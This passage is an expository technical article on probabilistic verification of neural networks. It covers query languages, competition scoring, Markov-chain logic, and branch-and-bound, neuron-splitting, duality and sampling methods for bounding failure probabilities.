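# Probabilistic guarantees for neural networks with stochastic dynamics or sampling

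## Why worst-case verification does not fit random systems

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about what a trained network will do. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody ran, a proof covers a whole set of inputs, usually an infinite one. Nearly all verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, treat the network as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input.

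Many systems built around neural networks are partly random. Wind pushes a drone while a network steers it, and a language model usually picks each piece of text by a random draw. In such systems almost any bad outcome has some probability, often a tiny one, so a useful proof shows that this probability is low. Researchers call the search for such proofs probabilistic verification.

### The standard problem and its query language

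Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual statement of the problem. A network $f$ takes a vector of $m$ numbers and returns a vector of $n$ numbers. A precondition $P$ picks out the inputs of interest, a postcondition $Q$ picks out the acceptable outputs, and the verifier has to decide whether

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{R}^m:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

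This is a worst-case specification, a requirement that must hold for every allowed input. The verifier either finds a counterexample, an $x$ for which $P(x)$ holds and $Q(f(x))$ fails, or proves that none exists. ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, suits this kind of specification. Its networks take five measurements of an aircraft and an approaching intruder and return one of five advisories. Property 3 forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is straight ahead and closing. Nothing in this problem is random, so a proof fully settles whether a network satisfies the property.

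Researchers write such requirements in a shared query language, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines its new version, which still covers only the worst case. A query declares one or more networks, names their inputs and outputs, and lists assertions about them. The assertions consist of sums, differences, products and comparisons, joined by "and" and "or". The grammar has no operator for a probability or an expected value and no way to declare a random variable. The semantics treats each model as a mathematical function and the whole query as a yes-or-no question of whether some input makes all the assertions true together. Users therefore describe the bad case and hope for a "no". They can require an output that represents a probability, such as a classifier's score for one class, to stay below 0.01, but this is still a worst-case requirement on a number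 the network computes. Roy and colleagues mention two proposed extensions, network derivatives and a format for proof certificates, and neither would let queries go beyond the worst case.

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, uses the same language. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. There is no verdict for "violated, with probability 0.001". Every benchmark, including the few whose proposers had not yet supplied a description, comes as VNN-LIB files, so none can include a probabilistic requirement.

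A few of the competition's benchmarks do involve randomness. One, cGAN, contains image generators that take a distance and a vector of four noise values. A program would normally draw the noise at random, but the benchmark restricts it to a small box and requires the correct result for every value in the box. LinearizeNN, built on a controller for a taxiing aircraft, does the same with two latent variables that represent changes in the surroundings, each ranging from −0.8 to 0.8. These benchmarks require only a proof over the box, but such a proof can support a probabilistic claim if one knows the probability that the values fall inside the box. For instance, four independent standard Gaussian values all stay within ±3 about 98.9% of the time, so a property proved on that box fails with probability at most 1.1%.

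Some tools go beyond the language by offering probabilistic results. NNV and its successor n2v include conformal methods, which calibrate on sampled data, and the NNV team notes that these give "only probabilistic guarantees". The developer of another entrant, SobolBox, describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Under the scoring rules, such a verdict counts the same as a proof.

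In a 2025 paper, Cordeiro and colleagues briefly noted, in a section on further directions, that networks, seen as programs, "would benefit from a probabilistic specification language", and they named one early project, ProbCompCert. They criticized VNN-LIB 1.0 at greater length because it had no formal semantics and allowed only one network per query. Version 2.0 fixes both problems but still does not support probabilistic specifications.

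### Two systems for which "never" is always false

A plant, in control engineering, is the physical system that a controller acts on, described by a rule for its next state. Take a very simple one:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t.$$

The state $x_t$ is a single number, $u_t$ is the controller's action, and $w_t$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. States between −1 and 1 are safe. A Gaussian distribution gives positive probability to every interval, however far from the mean, so the next state can be unsafe whatever the controller does. The property "never unsafe" is therefore false for every controller.

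Controllers that get the same worst-case verdict can still carry very different risks. One that steers back to 0 at every step leaves the safe range with probability about $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per step, while one that holds the state near 0.8 leaves it with probability 0.16, roughly 280,000 times as high. The safer controller fails with probability about 0.0006 over 1,000 steps, but it is certain to fail over an unlimited run because each step adds an independent chance of failure of the same size, so a requirement on a plant like this one needs a time limit.

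An engineer can cut the noise off at, say, five standard deviations and then apply worst-case verification. This is sound when the disturbance is physically bounded. Otherwise the cutoff is a modelling choice, and the result should include the probability that the noise exceeds it.

Language models break "never" for a different reason. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

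$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every token has positive probability. If the decoder, the rule that picks the next token, samples from these probabilities unchanged, the probability of a text $y$ of $n$ tokens is a product of $n$ positive factors. The requirement "never writes $y$" is therefore false for every prompt and every $y$, regardless of training. Training can make the factors very small but, in exact arithmetic, never zero. For example, a token whose score is 20 below the highest has probability at most $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. A real implementation can round an extremely small probability down to zero, and decoders that truncate the list of candidates, such as top-k, also produce zeros. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, makes the model a fixed function again, so the standard problem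 applies.

Faster verifiers would not help with either system. The answer "violated" is correct and easy to find, but it does not distinguish good systems from bad ones.

### Where the randomness enters

Randomness can enter through the inputs, the weights, the plant or the decoder. Inputs can be random because sensors are noisy or because other people behave unpredictably. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, use the example of a self-driving car with a probabilistic model of what pedestrians will do, where the goal is to guarantee that the probability of collision is small. A generative model also has random input when it samples a latent vector itself and feeds it to the network.

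Random weights occur in Bayesian neural networks, which hold a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value, and in Monte Carlo dropout networks, which switch off randomly chosen units each time they run. When the plant (the system being controlled) is random, verification concerns a random process over time. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) frames the problem as finding the probability that such a process reaches a target condition in finite time. The decoder is a source of randomness specific to language models. The network's computation can be entirely deterministic until the last step, which samples a token.

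### What the probability ranges over

A probabilistic specification requires the probability of an event to be at least, or at most, a stated threshold. Two specifications with the same numbers can mean different things, depending on which quantities are random and which are universally quantified.

In the average form, the inputs follow a distribution $D$ and the probability covers them:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x) \in S\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

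where $S$ is the set of safe outputs and $\varepsilon$ the failure probability one is willing to accept. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, work on this form, and most papers with "probabilistic verification" in the title mean something close to it.

Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, proposed a per-input form. Their network takes an ordinary input $x$ and a random latent vector $z$, and they require

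$$\forall x \in X:\quad \Pr_{z}\big[f(x, z) \in S\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Their reason was again the Gaussian problem. A latent variable can take an extreme value that makes the network's output meaningless, so a worst case over $z$ is vacuous, while a worst case over $x$ still makes sense. They tested the approach on a neural process, a network that learns a distribution over functions, trained on cumulative distribution functions. They certified an upper and a lower bound on the output for a window of inputs of width 0.02. For every input in the window, the output stays below the upper bound with probability at least 0.99, and above the lower bound with probability at least 0.99. Both bounds rose as the window moved to the right, as they should for functions that never decrease.

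Suppose a system has 1,000 equally likely inputs and always fails on one of them but never on the rest. The average form holds with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, but the per-input form fails for every $\varepsilon$ below 1. A system that fails one time in a thousand on each input satisfies both forms with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The per-input form implies the average form for any distribution over $X$, because the average of failure rates that are all at most $\varepsilon$ is also at most $\varepsilon$. The average form implies only a weaker bound on individual inputs. By Markov's inequality, if the overall failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, then inputs whose own failure rate exceeds $\delta$ have total probability at most $\varepsilon/\delta$. An overall rate of 0.0001 still allows 1% of inputs to fail 1% of the time.

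Work on Bayesian networks often puts "for every" inside the probability:

$$\Pr_{w}\big[\forall x \in X:\ f_w(x) \in S\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) and *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) require a single draw of the weights $w$ to be safe on all inputs simultaneously, which is stronger than requiring each input to be safe with high probability. For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely weight settings and 1,000 inputs, and setting $i$ fails only on input $i$, then each input fails with probability 0.001, but the probability of drawing a setting that is safe on every input is zero. The per-input form suits a network that redraws its weights for each query, while the simultaneous form suits a developer who draws the weights once and releases the result, since anyone can then search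 for an input on which that particular network fails. The simultaneous form is also hard to check, because deciding whether even one draw is safe is a full worst-case verification problem. That problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all cases in a reasonable time as networks grow.

Berrada and colleagues gave a template that covers both the average and per-input forms. It takes a set of input distributions and requires a chosen function of the output distribution to be at most zero for every input distribution in the set. The average form uses a set with one member, and the per-input form uses a set of distributions that each put all their weight on a single point. Intermediate sets cover cases where an engineer knows the noise only roughly.

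### Markov chains and PCTL

A Markov chain describes a system that moves randomly from state to state over time, with fixed probabilities for each move. The probabilities of leaving a state for each possible next state add up to 1 and don't depend on earlier states. A noisy plant under a fixed policy (the network that chooses the controller's action from the current state) forms a Markov chain, because the policy determines the action and the noise then determines the probability of each next state. A language model with a fixed decoder also forms a Markov chain if the state is the whole text so far.

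Consider a drone with three states. Each minute, a flying drone keeps flying with probability 0.9, lands with probability 0.099 and crashes with probability 0.001. A landed drone stays landed and a crashed drone stays crashed. Engineers state requirements on such chains in PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic. Its reachability operator has the form

$$P_{\le p}\,[\,F\ \text{target}\,],$$

where $F$ stands for "eventually". The formula is true in a state if the runs that start there and at some point visit the target have total probability at most $p$.

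To check it for the drone, let $q$ be the probability that a flying drone ever crashes. It crashes in the next minute with probability 0.001, or it is still flying with probability 0.9 and faces the same odds again, so

$$q = 0.001 + 0.9\,q, \qquad q = 0.01.$$

The requirement $P_{\le 0.01}[F\ \text{crashed}]$ therefore holds in the flying state, but $P_{\le 0.005}[F\ \text{crashed}]$ does not. PCTL also allows a time limit. The probability of a crash within ten minutes is $0.01 \times (1 - 0.9^{10})$, about 0.0065. The same method works for a larger chain, with one linear equation for each state from which the target is reachable but not certain. The worst-case requirement "no run reaches a crash" is false here, and would still be false if the crash probability were one in a trillion.

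### Sound bounds, statistical guarantees and estimates

A reported failure probability may be a sound bound, a statistical guarantee or an estimate. For the earlier controller that steers to 0, the Gaussian formula proves that the probability of leaving the safe range in one step is below $6 \times 10^{-7}$. This is a sound bound, a limit on a probability that is proved correct under the stated model. An engineer who does not know the formula could simulate 10,000 steps from the same starting point, almost certainly without seeing a failure. She could then claim with 95% confidence that the probability is at most 0.0003. This is a statistical guarantee, which means that the whole procedure, repeated many times, would give a false bound at most one time in twenty. If she instead divided 0 failures by 10,000 steps and reported zero, she would have an estimate, which comes with no proof or confidence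 level and in this case is wrong.

The sound bound is about 500 times tighter than the statistical one, but it depends on the Gaussian model, and a few violent gusts would make it false for the real machine. With data from real flights, the engineer would not need that model, but she would have to assume that future flights resemble the ones she sampled.

Li and colleagues compute sound bounds, meaning a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for verification by sampling, gives statistical guarantees, since it calculates how many samples are needed for a claim at a given probability. Dvijotham and colleagues rule out plain estimates for verification. The literature uses terms loosely, and "probabilistic guarantee" most loosely of all. It can mean a certainly true statement about a probability, or a statement that is itself only probably true.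 The NNV team's remark about its conformal method has the second meaning.

### Should a deterministic network get a probabilistic requirement?

With Gaussian noise or unrestricted sampling, the worst-case requirement is unsatisfiable, so any guarantee must be probabilistic. *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) argues that correctness should be probabilistic for ordinary deterministic networks too, for two reasons. First, real-world inputs come from some distribution, so a network that lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs might reasonably count as robust. Second, training is a random process, which makes it highly unlikely that any trained network behaves correctly over its entire input space.

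Their short paper offers this as an informal hypothesis, without experiments. The first reason is stronger, because the second explains why failures will exist but does not show that anyone should tolerate them. The proposal also needs an input distribution, which they admit is typically unknown and has to be approximated from data. They want to combine sampling with symbolic analysis of the network because sampling alone can take a prohibitive number of runs when violations are rare. Cordeiro and colleagues provide some indirect support. They argue that a specification should cover only inputs the network will actually encounter, and that nobody has a precise mathematical description of those inputs. Current practice uses small regions around the training examples instead.

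Worst-case verification is still useful against an adversary, who does not draw inputs at random. In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019), the input set for worst-case verification can represent everything an attacker could craft, while the disturbance in probabilistic verification is random and may be unbounded. Adversarial examples, inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that flip a classifier's answer, can be so rare that random noise practically never produces one, but an attacker who searches for them still finds them. A failure probability of one in a billion under $D$ therefore gives no protection against an attacker who chooses inputs without regard to $D$.

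This objection applies to the average form but not to the per-input form. The per-input form covers every input, so an attacker may choose the input freely (by repeatedly rewriting a prompt, say), and the probability is only over draws that the attacker does not control. The attacker can still try repeatedly. If each draw has a failure probability of 0.0001, 10,000 independent tries have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the threshold $\varepsilon$ has to account for the number of tries.

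## Random inputs and random weights passed through a network

When nobody chooses the inputs maliciously, the average form is the natural requirement. Its simplest case is a fixed network $f$ that runs once, on an input $x$ from a known distribution $D$. The task is to find sound bounds on the probability

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x) \text{ satisfies } Q\big].$$

### Why counting is harder than finding one counterexample

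A worst-case verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but a program that computes $p$ exactly has to account for all of them. Suppose the input is $n$ independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs plus a constant, can compute AND, OR and NOT on bits. So for any logical formula there is a network of similar size that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Deciding whether the output can ever be 1 is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The probability that the output is 1 equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$, so computing it exactly is as hard as counting those assignments.

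Problems of this kind, which count solutions when any proposed solution is quick to check, make up the class #P (read "sharp P"). Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, cite a proof by Marzari and colleagues that #DNN verification, the counting problem for a network with uniformly distributed inputs, is #P-complete. This means that it belongs to #P and that every other problem in #P reduces to it in polynomial time. Probabilistic verification in general also allows other distributions and requirements that combine several probabilities. Because it includes #DNN verification as a special case, it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P.

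An exact count also answers the yes-or-no question, since one only has to check whether the count is zero, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't give the count. For a formula that is an OR of simple clauses, finding one satisfying assignment is trivial, yet counting all of them is #P-complete.

The hardness result concerns exact values in the worst case, and as Boetius and colleagues point out, it does not determine which problems are solvable in practice. To prove "$p$ is at least 0.99", a verifier only needs a lower bound above 0.99 and can leave some of the inputs undecided. (Another way out is to settle for a statistical guarantee from random sampling.)

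### Branch and bound on a single neuron

Branch and bound splits the input region into boxes and keeps a running total of the probability it has settled. It starts from the trivial bounds $0 \le p \le 1$ and repeats four steps:

1. Take an undecided box and compute a range that certainly contains the network's output everywhere in it.
2. If the whole range satisfies $Q$, add the box's probability to the lower bound.
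3. If the whole range violates $Q$, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
4. Otherwise, cut the box into smaller ones and return them to the list.

The simplest tool for step 1 is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit through the network one operation at a time.

A network with one neuron computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and the requirement is $y \le 0.5$. Over the whole square, $y$ ranges from 0 to 1, so the square is undecided. Halving each axis gives four squares, each with probability 0.25. In three of them, at least one input is at most 0.5, so $x_1 + x_2 \le 1.5$ and $y \le 0.5$, which proves the requirement. In the fourth, both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1 and $y$ still ranges from 0 to 1, so that square stays undecided. The probability that the requirement holds is therefore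 bounded by $[0.75, 1]$.

Cutting this last square in the same way gives four squares of probability 0.0625 each. In the square nearest the origin, both inputs are at most 0.75, so $y$ is at most 0.5 and the lower bound rises to 0.8125. In the square farthest from it, both inputs are at least 0.75, so $y$ is at least 0.5, with equality only at (0.75, 0.75). That point has probability zero, so the square counts as refuted and the upper bound falls to 0.9375. (A program that requires strict violation everywhere would keep cutting around that point and approach the same value.) The other two squares stay undecided because the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$ runs through them. The true value is 0.875, because the violating inputs form a triangle of area 0.125.

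In every later round, each undecided square yields one proved square, one refuted square and two undecided ones. This halves the gap between the bounds and doubles the number of undecided squares. After nine rounds, the gap is just under 0.001 and 256 squares are still undecided.

The bounds are valid at every stage, so the program can stop as soon as they show whether the requirement holds. Two rounds are enough for "$p \ge 0.8$", but no number of rounds is enough for "$p \ge 0.875$" because the lower bound approaches the threshold without reaching it. Boetius and colleagues have to exclude such ties, and outputs that equal the limit with positive probability, to prove that their version always finishes.

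The proved boxes don't overlap and contain only inputs that satisfy $Q$, so their total probability is a lower bound on $p$. The same argument applied to the refuted boxes gives the upper bound. This soundness proof requires valid output ranges and exact box probabilities, but Boetius and colleagues do not account for floating-point rounding when they add up probabilities. They say the method can be extended to do so.

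### From one neuron to ACAS Xu

PV, the program by Boetius and colleagues, follows the same four steps but handles many boxes at once on a graphics processor. It always picks the boxes with the largest probability, because settling those would tighten the bounds most. It bounds the network's output with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. CROWN is a standard method that encloses the output between two linear functions of the input and usually gives narrower ranges. To choose which axis to cut, PV tries each one with interval arithmetic, which takes less compute, and estimates which cut would help most.

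PV also handles unbounded inputs such as Gaussian noise. It cuts an unbounded axis at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining tail has too little probability to be selected again. PV needs a direct formula for the probability of a box, which exists for independent variables with known cumulative distributions and for mixtures of them. Correlated Gaussian inputs have no such formula, but one can write them as $Az + \mu$, where the entries of $z$ are independent standard Gaussians, and treat this linear map as an extra first layer of the network.

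Some requirements combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion, compares a network's approval rates for a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, and a common version requires the ratio of the first to the second to be at least 0.8. PV bounds each probability separately and applies interval arithmetic to the ratio. If the disadvantaged group's rate is between 0.50 and 0.52 and the advantaged group's is between 0.60 and 0.62, the ratio is at least 0.50/0.62, or about 0.806, which proves the requirement without computing either rate exactly.

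PV is much faster than earlier sound verifiers. On fairness problems, it took less than a minute to solve instances that the earlier tool FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. On a robustness case study with ACAS Xu, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner. FairSquare refines its boxes with a logic solver, which takes a lot of computation, whereas PV uses cutting and bounding techniques from the fastest worst-case verifiers.

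### What happens as the number of inputs grows

In the one-neuron example, the boundary between good and bad inputs was a line. With $n$ inputs, it is a surface of dimension $n-1$. If the program cuts every axis evenly, halving the gap multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about $2^{n-1}$. This factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, 256 for nine inputs, and a 236-digit number for a small image of 784 pixels.

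Li and colleagues try to use fewer cuts by placing them better. Their program runs the network on sample points in an undecided box, keeps mostly those whose outputs lie near the safety limit, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's axis-parallel cuts roughly follow the boundary, and its leaves become the new boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. CROWN then checks each hull. The samples only determine where to cut, so the bounds remain valid even if an unlucky sample wastes time.

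Li and colleagues tested nine of the ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 neurons, on a requirement about the "clear of conflict" advisory. The gap between the lower and upper bounds was 0.015 to 0.076, and the runs took 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool limited to ReLU networks, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 and took 145 to 747 seconds. Li and colleagues got their smallest gap on the network they had used to tune their settings, so that result may somewhat overstate the method's performance.

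Plain branch and bound, which always halves the longest edge, did not finish any of the nine within two hours. This is not evidence against PV's 21 seconds, because the property was different and PV uses a more sophisticated rule to choose its cuts. The comparison on a second set of networks, with tanh neurons instead of ReLU, is more informative because the plain method also returned bounds there. With a 30-minute limit, it left gaps of 0.016 to 0.232, and the regression trees left gaps of 0.014 to 0.078.

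The results are much worse with nine inputs. Li and colleagues report gaps of roughly 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65 on four test cases from a rocket-landing controller of only 100 neurons. The last gap is so wide that the result is almost uninformative about safety. They stopped refining any box once its probability fell below 0.001, a hundred times the limit they used for ACAS Xu, so a longer run would narrow the gaps. But with boxes that small, a gap of 0.65 means that more than 650 were still undecided, and each would need further cuts in nine dimensions. They write that the method "still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case".

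Boxes have a second weakness with many inputs, which better cuts don't remove. If a neuron adds up 784 independent noise values, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum has standard deviation $28\sigma$. A box that allows each value to reach $3\sigma$ also contains the corner where they all reach it together. The sum there is $2352\sigma$, or 84 standard deviations from its mean. This practically never happens, but the output range for the box has to include it.

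### Splitting on neurons

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the neurons instead of using boxes. A ReLU neuron returns 0 when its incoming sum $z$ is negative and $z$ otherwise, so it is linear as long as $z$ keeps the same sign. If $z$ can take either sign, the program creates one branch for each case. Each branch has one fewer nonlinearity to approximate, so CROWN-style linear bounds enclose the network's output more tightly. The lower bound for a branch is the probability that the linear lower limit on the output is positive and the branch's sign conditions certainly hold. Adding up the bounds for all branches gives bounds on $p$.

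This takes a single split on the one-neuron example. In the branch $x_1 + x_2 < 1$, which has probability 0.5, the output is 0 and satisfies the requirement. In the other branch, $y$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and the part with $y \le 0.5$ has probability 0.375. The sum is the true value, 0.875, which cutting boxes only approaches. For any network, the process ends after finitely many splits, because there are finitely many neurons and the bounds are exact once every sign is fixed.

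Wang and Tsiotras compared the two approaches by checking whether a network kept its correct answer with probability at least 0.95 when they added small Gaussian noise to its inputs. On a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, PV decided a third of the cases within two minutes, while splitting on neurons decided all of them in a quarter of a second on average. The next table shows results on benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, with the better of two BaB-prob variants. Any verdict within 120 seconds, "true" or "false", counts as a success, and the average times include failures.

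| Benchmark | Inputs | PV (splits inputs) | BaB-prob (splits neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100%, 0.08 s | 95%, 21 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92%, 15 s | 48%, 64 s |
| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 92%, 20 s | 100%, 9 s |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 42%, 74 s | 99.8%, 1 s |
| Collins RUL | 400–800 | 94%, 9 s | 97%, 5 s |
| ReLU splitter (digits) | 784 | 19%, 98 s | 100%, 2 s |
| Cora | 784–3,072 | 17%, 99 s | 59%, 61 s |
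| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7%, 112 s | 57%, 57 s |

Input splitting still performs best on ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN, which have very few inputs, but it is far behind by 30 inputs. The queries in Collins RUL, an apparent exception, were mostly easy. PROVEN, an older tool that computes linear bounds once and never splits, decided 92% of them.

With neuron splitting, the difficulty depends on the network rather than the inputs, because $k$ neurons of uncertain sign allow up to $2^k$ branches. On digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, the success rate fell from 100% with two hidden layers to 57% with ten. It was 33% on the hardest of the CIFAR-10 image classifiers, a convolutional network with four hidden layers. The best order for the splits depended on the type of network. Splitting layer by layer from first to last worked best for fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, a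 rule that also estimates how much each split would improve the bound needed up to a hundred times fewer splits.

Having many inputs also makes it hard to compute the probability of a branch. A branch is no longer a box but a region with many slanted faces, and its probability has no simple formula. For Gaussian inputs, exact calculation is possible in principle but slow with hundreds of inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities by random sampling in their experiments. They prove that the method is sound, but because of the sampling, the verdicts in the table for BaB-prob are statistical guarantees. Their confidence exceeded 99.99% on nearly all problems, which is enough for most purposes, but the success rates don't show that these guarantees differ in kind from PV's.

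### When the input distribution is only partly known

All these methods assume that the distribution of the inputs is known. A probability box, or p-box, loosens this assumption. It sets a lower and an upper curve for the cumulative distribution function and covers every distribution whose curve runs between them. Suppose sensor noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, but its mean could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. The probability that the noise stays below 2 is then between 0.971 and 0.982. More computation can't narrow this range, because it comes from not knowing the mean.

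An earlier method pushes p-boxes through ReLU networks as sets and obtains guaranteed bounds on the probability that a property holds. The sets overestimate the network's possible outputs, so the bounds are wider than the p-box alone justifies. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, send sample points through the network instead. They prove that the result represents the output uncertainty accurately, with an error bound, if the samples cover the input p-box densely enough, and they show how to construct such coverings. They applied this to ACAS Xu, both as a verifier and as a benchmark for the older method. The second use seems more interesting because, if the set-based range is much wider than the sampled one, the excess comes from the computation and a better algorithm could remove it.

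The number of points in a dense covering grows quickly with the number of inputs. A regular grid with ten points per input needs 100,000 points for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and a billion for nine inputs, so this approach, too, is practical only for networks with few inputs.

### Networks with random weights

In a Bayesian neural network or a network with Monte Carlo dropout, the network itself is random. One could find boxes of weights that give safe outputs and add up their probabilities, as with inputs, but there are far more weights than inputs. A layer that connects 784 pixels to 128 neurons has 100,352 of them. If they are independent Gaussians, the interval within three standard deviations of the mean contains 99.73% of each weight's probability, but the box formed by these intervals contains only about $10^{-118}$ of the joint probability. To contain 99% of it, the box would have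 to extend about 5.3 standard deviations from the mean in both directions for every weight, and the output range over such a box will often be too wide to prove that the outputs are safe. Boetius and colleagues restrict PV to fixed weights because the distributions would otherwise have far too many dimensions.

Berrada and colleagues use duality, an optimization technique that replaces a hard maximization with several easy ones whose total is never below the true maximum. To illustrate, suppose a small network has an input $x$ between 0 and 1. Dropout sets the input to 0 with probability one half and doubles it otherwise, which gives a hidden value $h$ between 0 and 2. The output is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$, and the goal is to bound its expected value from above. A worst-case analysis treats $h$ as always 2 and gives a bound of 1. The true maximum is 0.5, reached at $x = 1$, where $h$ is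 2 only half the time.

The worst-case analysis treats $h$ as free and ignores the coin flip that produces it. Duality restores part of this information. Pick any function $\lambda(h)$, called a multiplier. Subtracting its average and adding it back changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1) - \lambda(h)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(h)\big].$$

Next, maximize the two terms separately. The first may use any $h$ from 0 to 2, and the second any $x$ from 0 to 1, with $h$ drawn from $x$ by the coin flip. The two terms no longer have to agree on $h$. This can only raise the total, since every combination the real network can produce is still allowed. Hence

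$$\max_x \mathbb{E}[y] \;\le\; \max_{0 \le h \le 2}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1) - \lambda(h)\big) \;+\; \max_{0 \le x \le 1} \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(h) \mid x\big]$$

for every choice of $\lambda$. Try $\lambda(h) = \theta h$. The average of $h$ is $x$, so for $\theta \ge 0$ the second term is $\theta$. With $\theta = 0$ the bound is 1, the same as the worst case. With $\theta = 0.25$ it is 0.75. With $\theta = 0.5$ the first term drops to 0 and the bound is 0.5, which is exact.

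Berrada and colleagues cut the link between every pair of neighbouring layers in this way, with one multiplier for each cut. The original problem is a search over probability distributions of activations. After the cuts, each intermediate layer contributes a term that is linear in its distribution. Such a term is largest when all the probability sits on a single point, so the program only has to find one worst activation vector per layer. It adjusts the multipliers by gradient descent to lower the total. The inner problems can be solved approximately during the descent, but the final evaluation must be exact or err on the high side. A final total of at most zero proves the requirement.

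They also prove that some choice of multipliers always gives the exact answer for requirements on an expected value. The ideal $\lambda$ at each layer is the expected final score, given the activations so far. Computing that function is as hard as solving the original problem, so their experiments mostly use linear multipliers.

These already helped on a Bayesian digit classifier with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Under a small worst-case change to each pixel, the share of test images with a proof of correct classification rose from 60.2% with plain bound propagation to 74.6%. This added about 520 seconds to a runtime of 16 seconds. For a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons, the share rose only from 39.4% to 42.4%.

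They also certified how well a dropout network's low confidence identifies images from outside its training data. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. For the largest network, trained on CIFAR-10, bound propagation could guarantee nothing, while the new method guaranteed an AUC of 29.5%, which is still worse than guessing. Attacks could not push the AUC below 67.4%, so the true worst-case AUC lies between 29.5% and 67.4%. For a small digit network with 256 neurons, the guarantee was 65.0%, which is better than guessing.

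In another experiment, the weights were fixed and the input noise could follow any distribution in a family with bounded values and thin tails. Linear multipliers, which use only the mean of the noise, guaranteed an AUC of 5.6%, hardly more than the 5.4% from a worst-case analysis. Adding an exponential term, which also accounts for the thin tails, raised the guarantee to 23.2%.

The method requires every layer's output to be bounded, which is a problem for Bayesian networks with Gaussian weights because those weights are unbounded. Berrada and colleagues therefore truncate the weight distributions at three standard deviations. For a random input with a few dimensions, one could add the probability of the discarded tails to the failure bound. With 100,352 weights, however, almost every draw from the original network has at least one weight beyond the cutoff. The proof therefore covers the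 truncated network, and it applies to the original only if somebody trains or deploys it in truncated form.

The certificates also concern the average prediction over all possible weights. Berrada and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people average over many draws when they use Bayesian networks, so the simultaneous form is stronger than they need. In practice the average covers a limited number of draws, perhaps a few dozen, and can differ from the certified value. In 2024, Wicker and colleagues published *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* and *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*. The second goes beyond a single forward pass to systems that must reach a goal over time without entering an unsafe state.

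## What a finite number of samples can guarantee

Branch and bound and duality both need the network's weights, but sampling only requires running the system and checking each result, so it also works on a flight simulator or a commercial language model. However, it gives statistical guarantees instead of sound bounds. Most of the methods below assume that the runs are independent and that each fails with the same unknown probability $p$.

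### Runs without a failure

If every run fails with probability $p$, then $n$ runs in a row succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $p$ gives the zero-failure bound:

$$p \le 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

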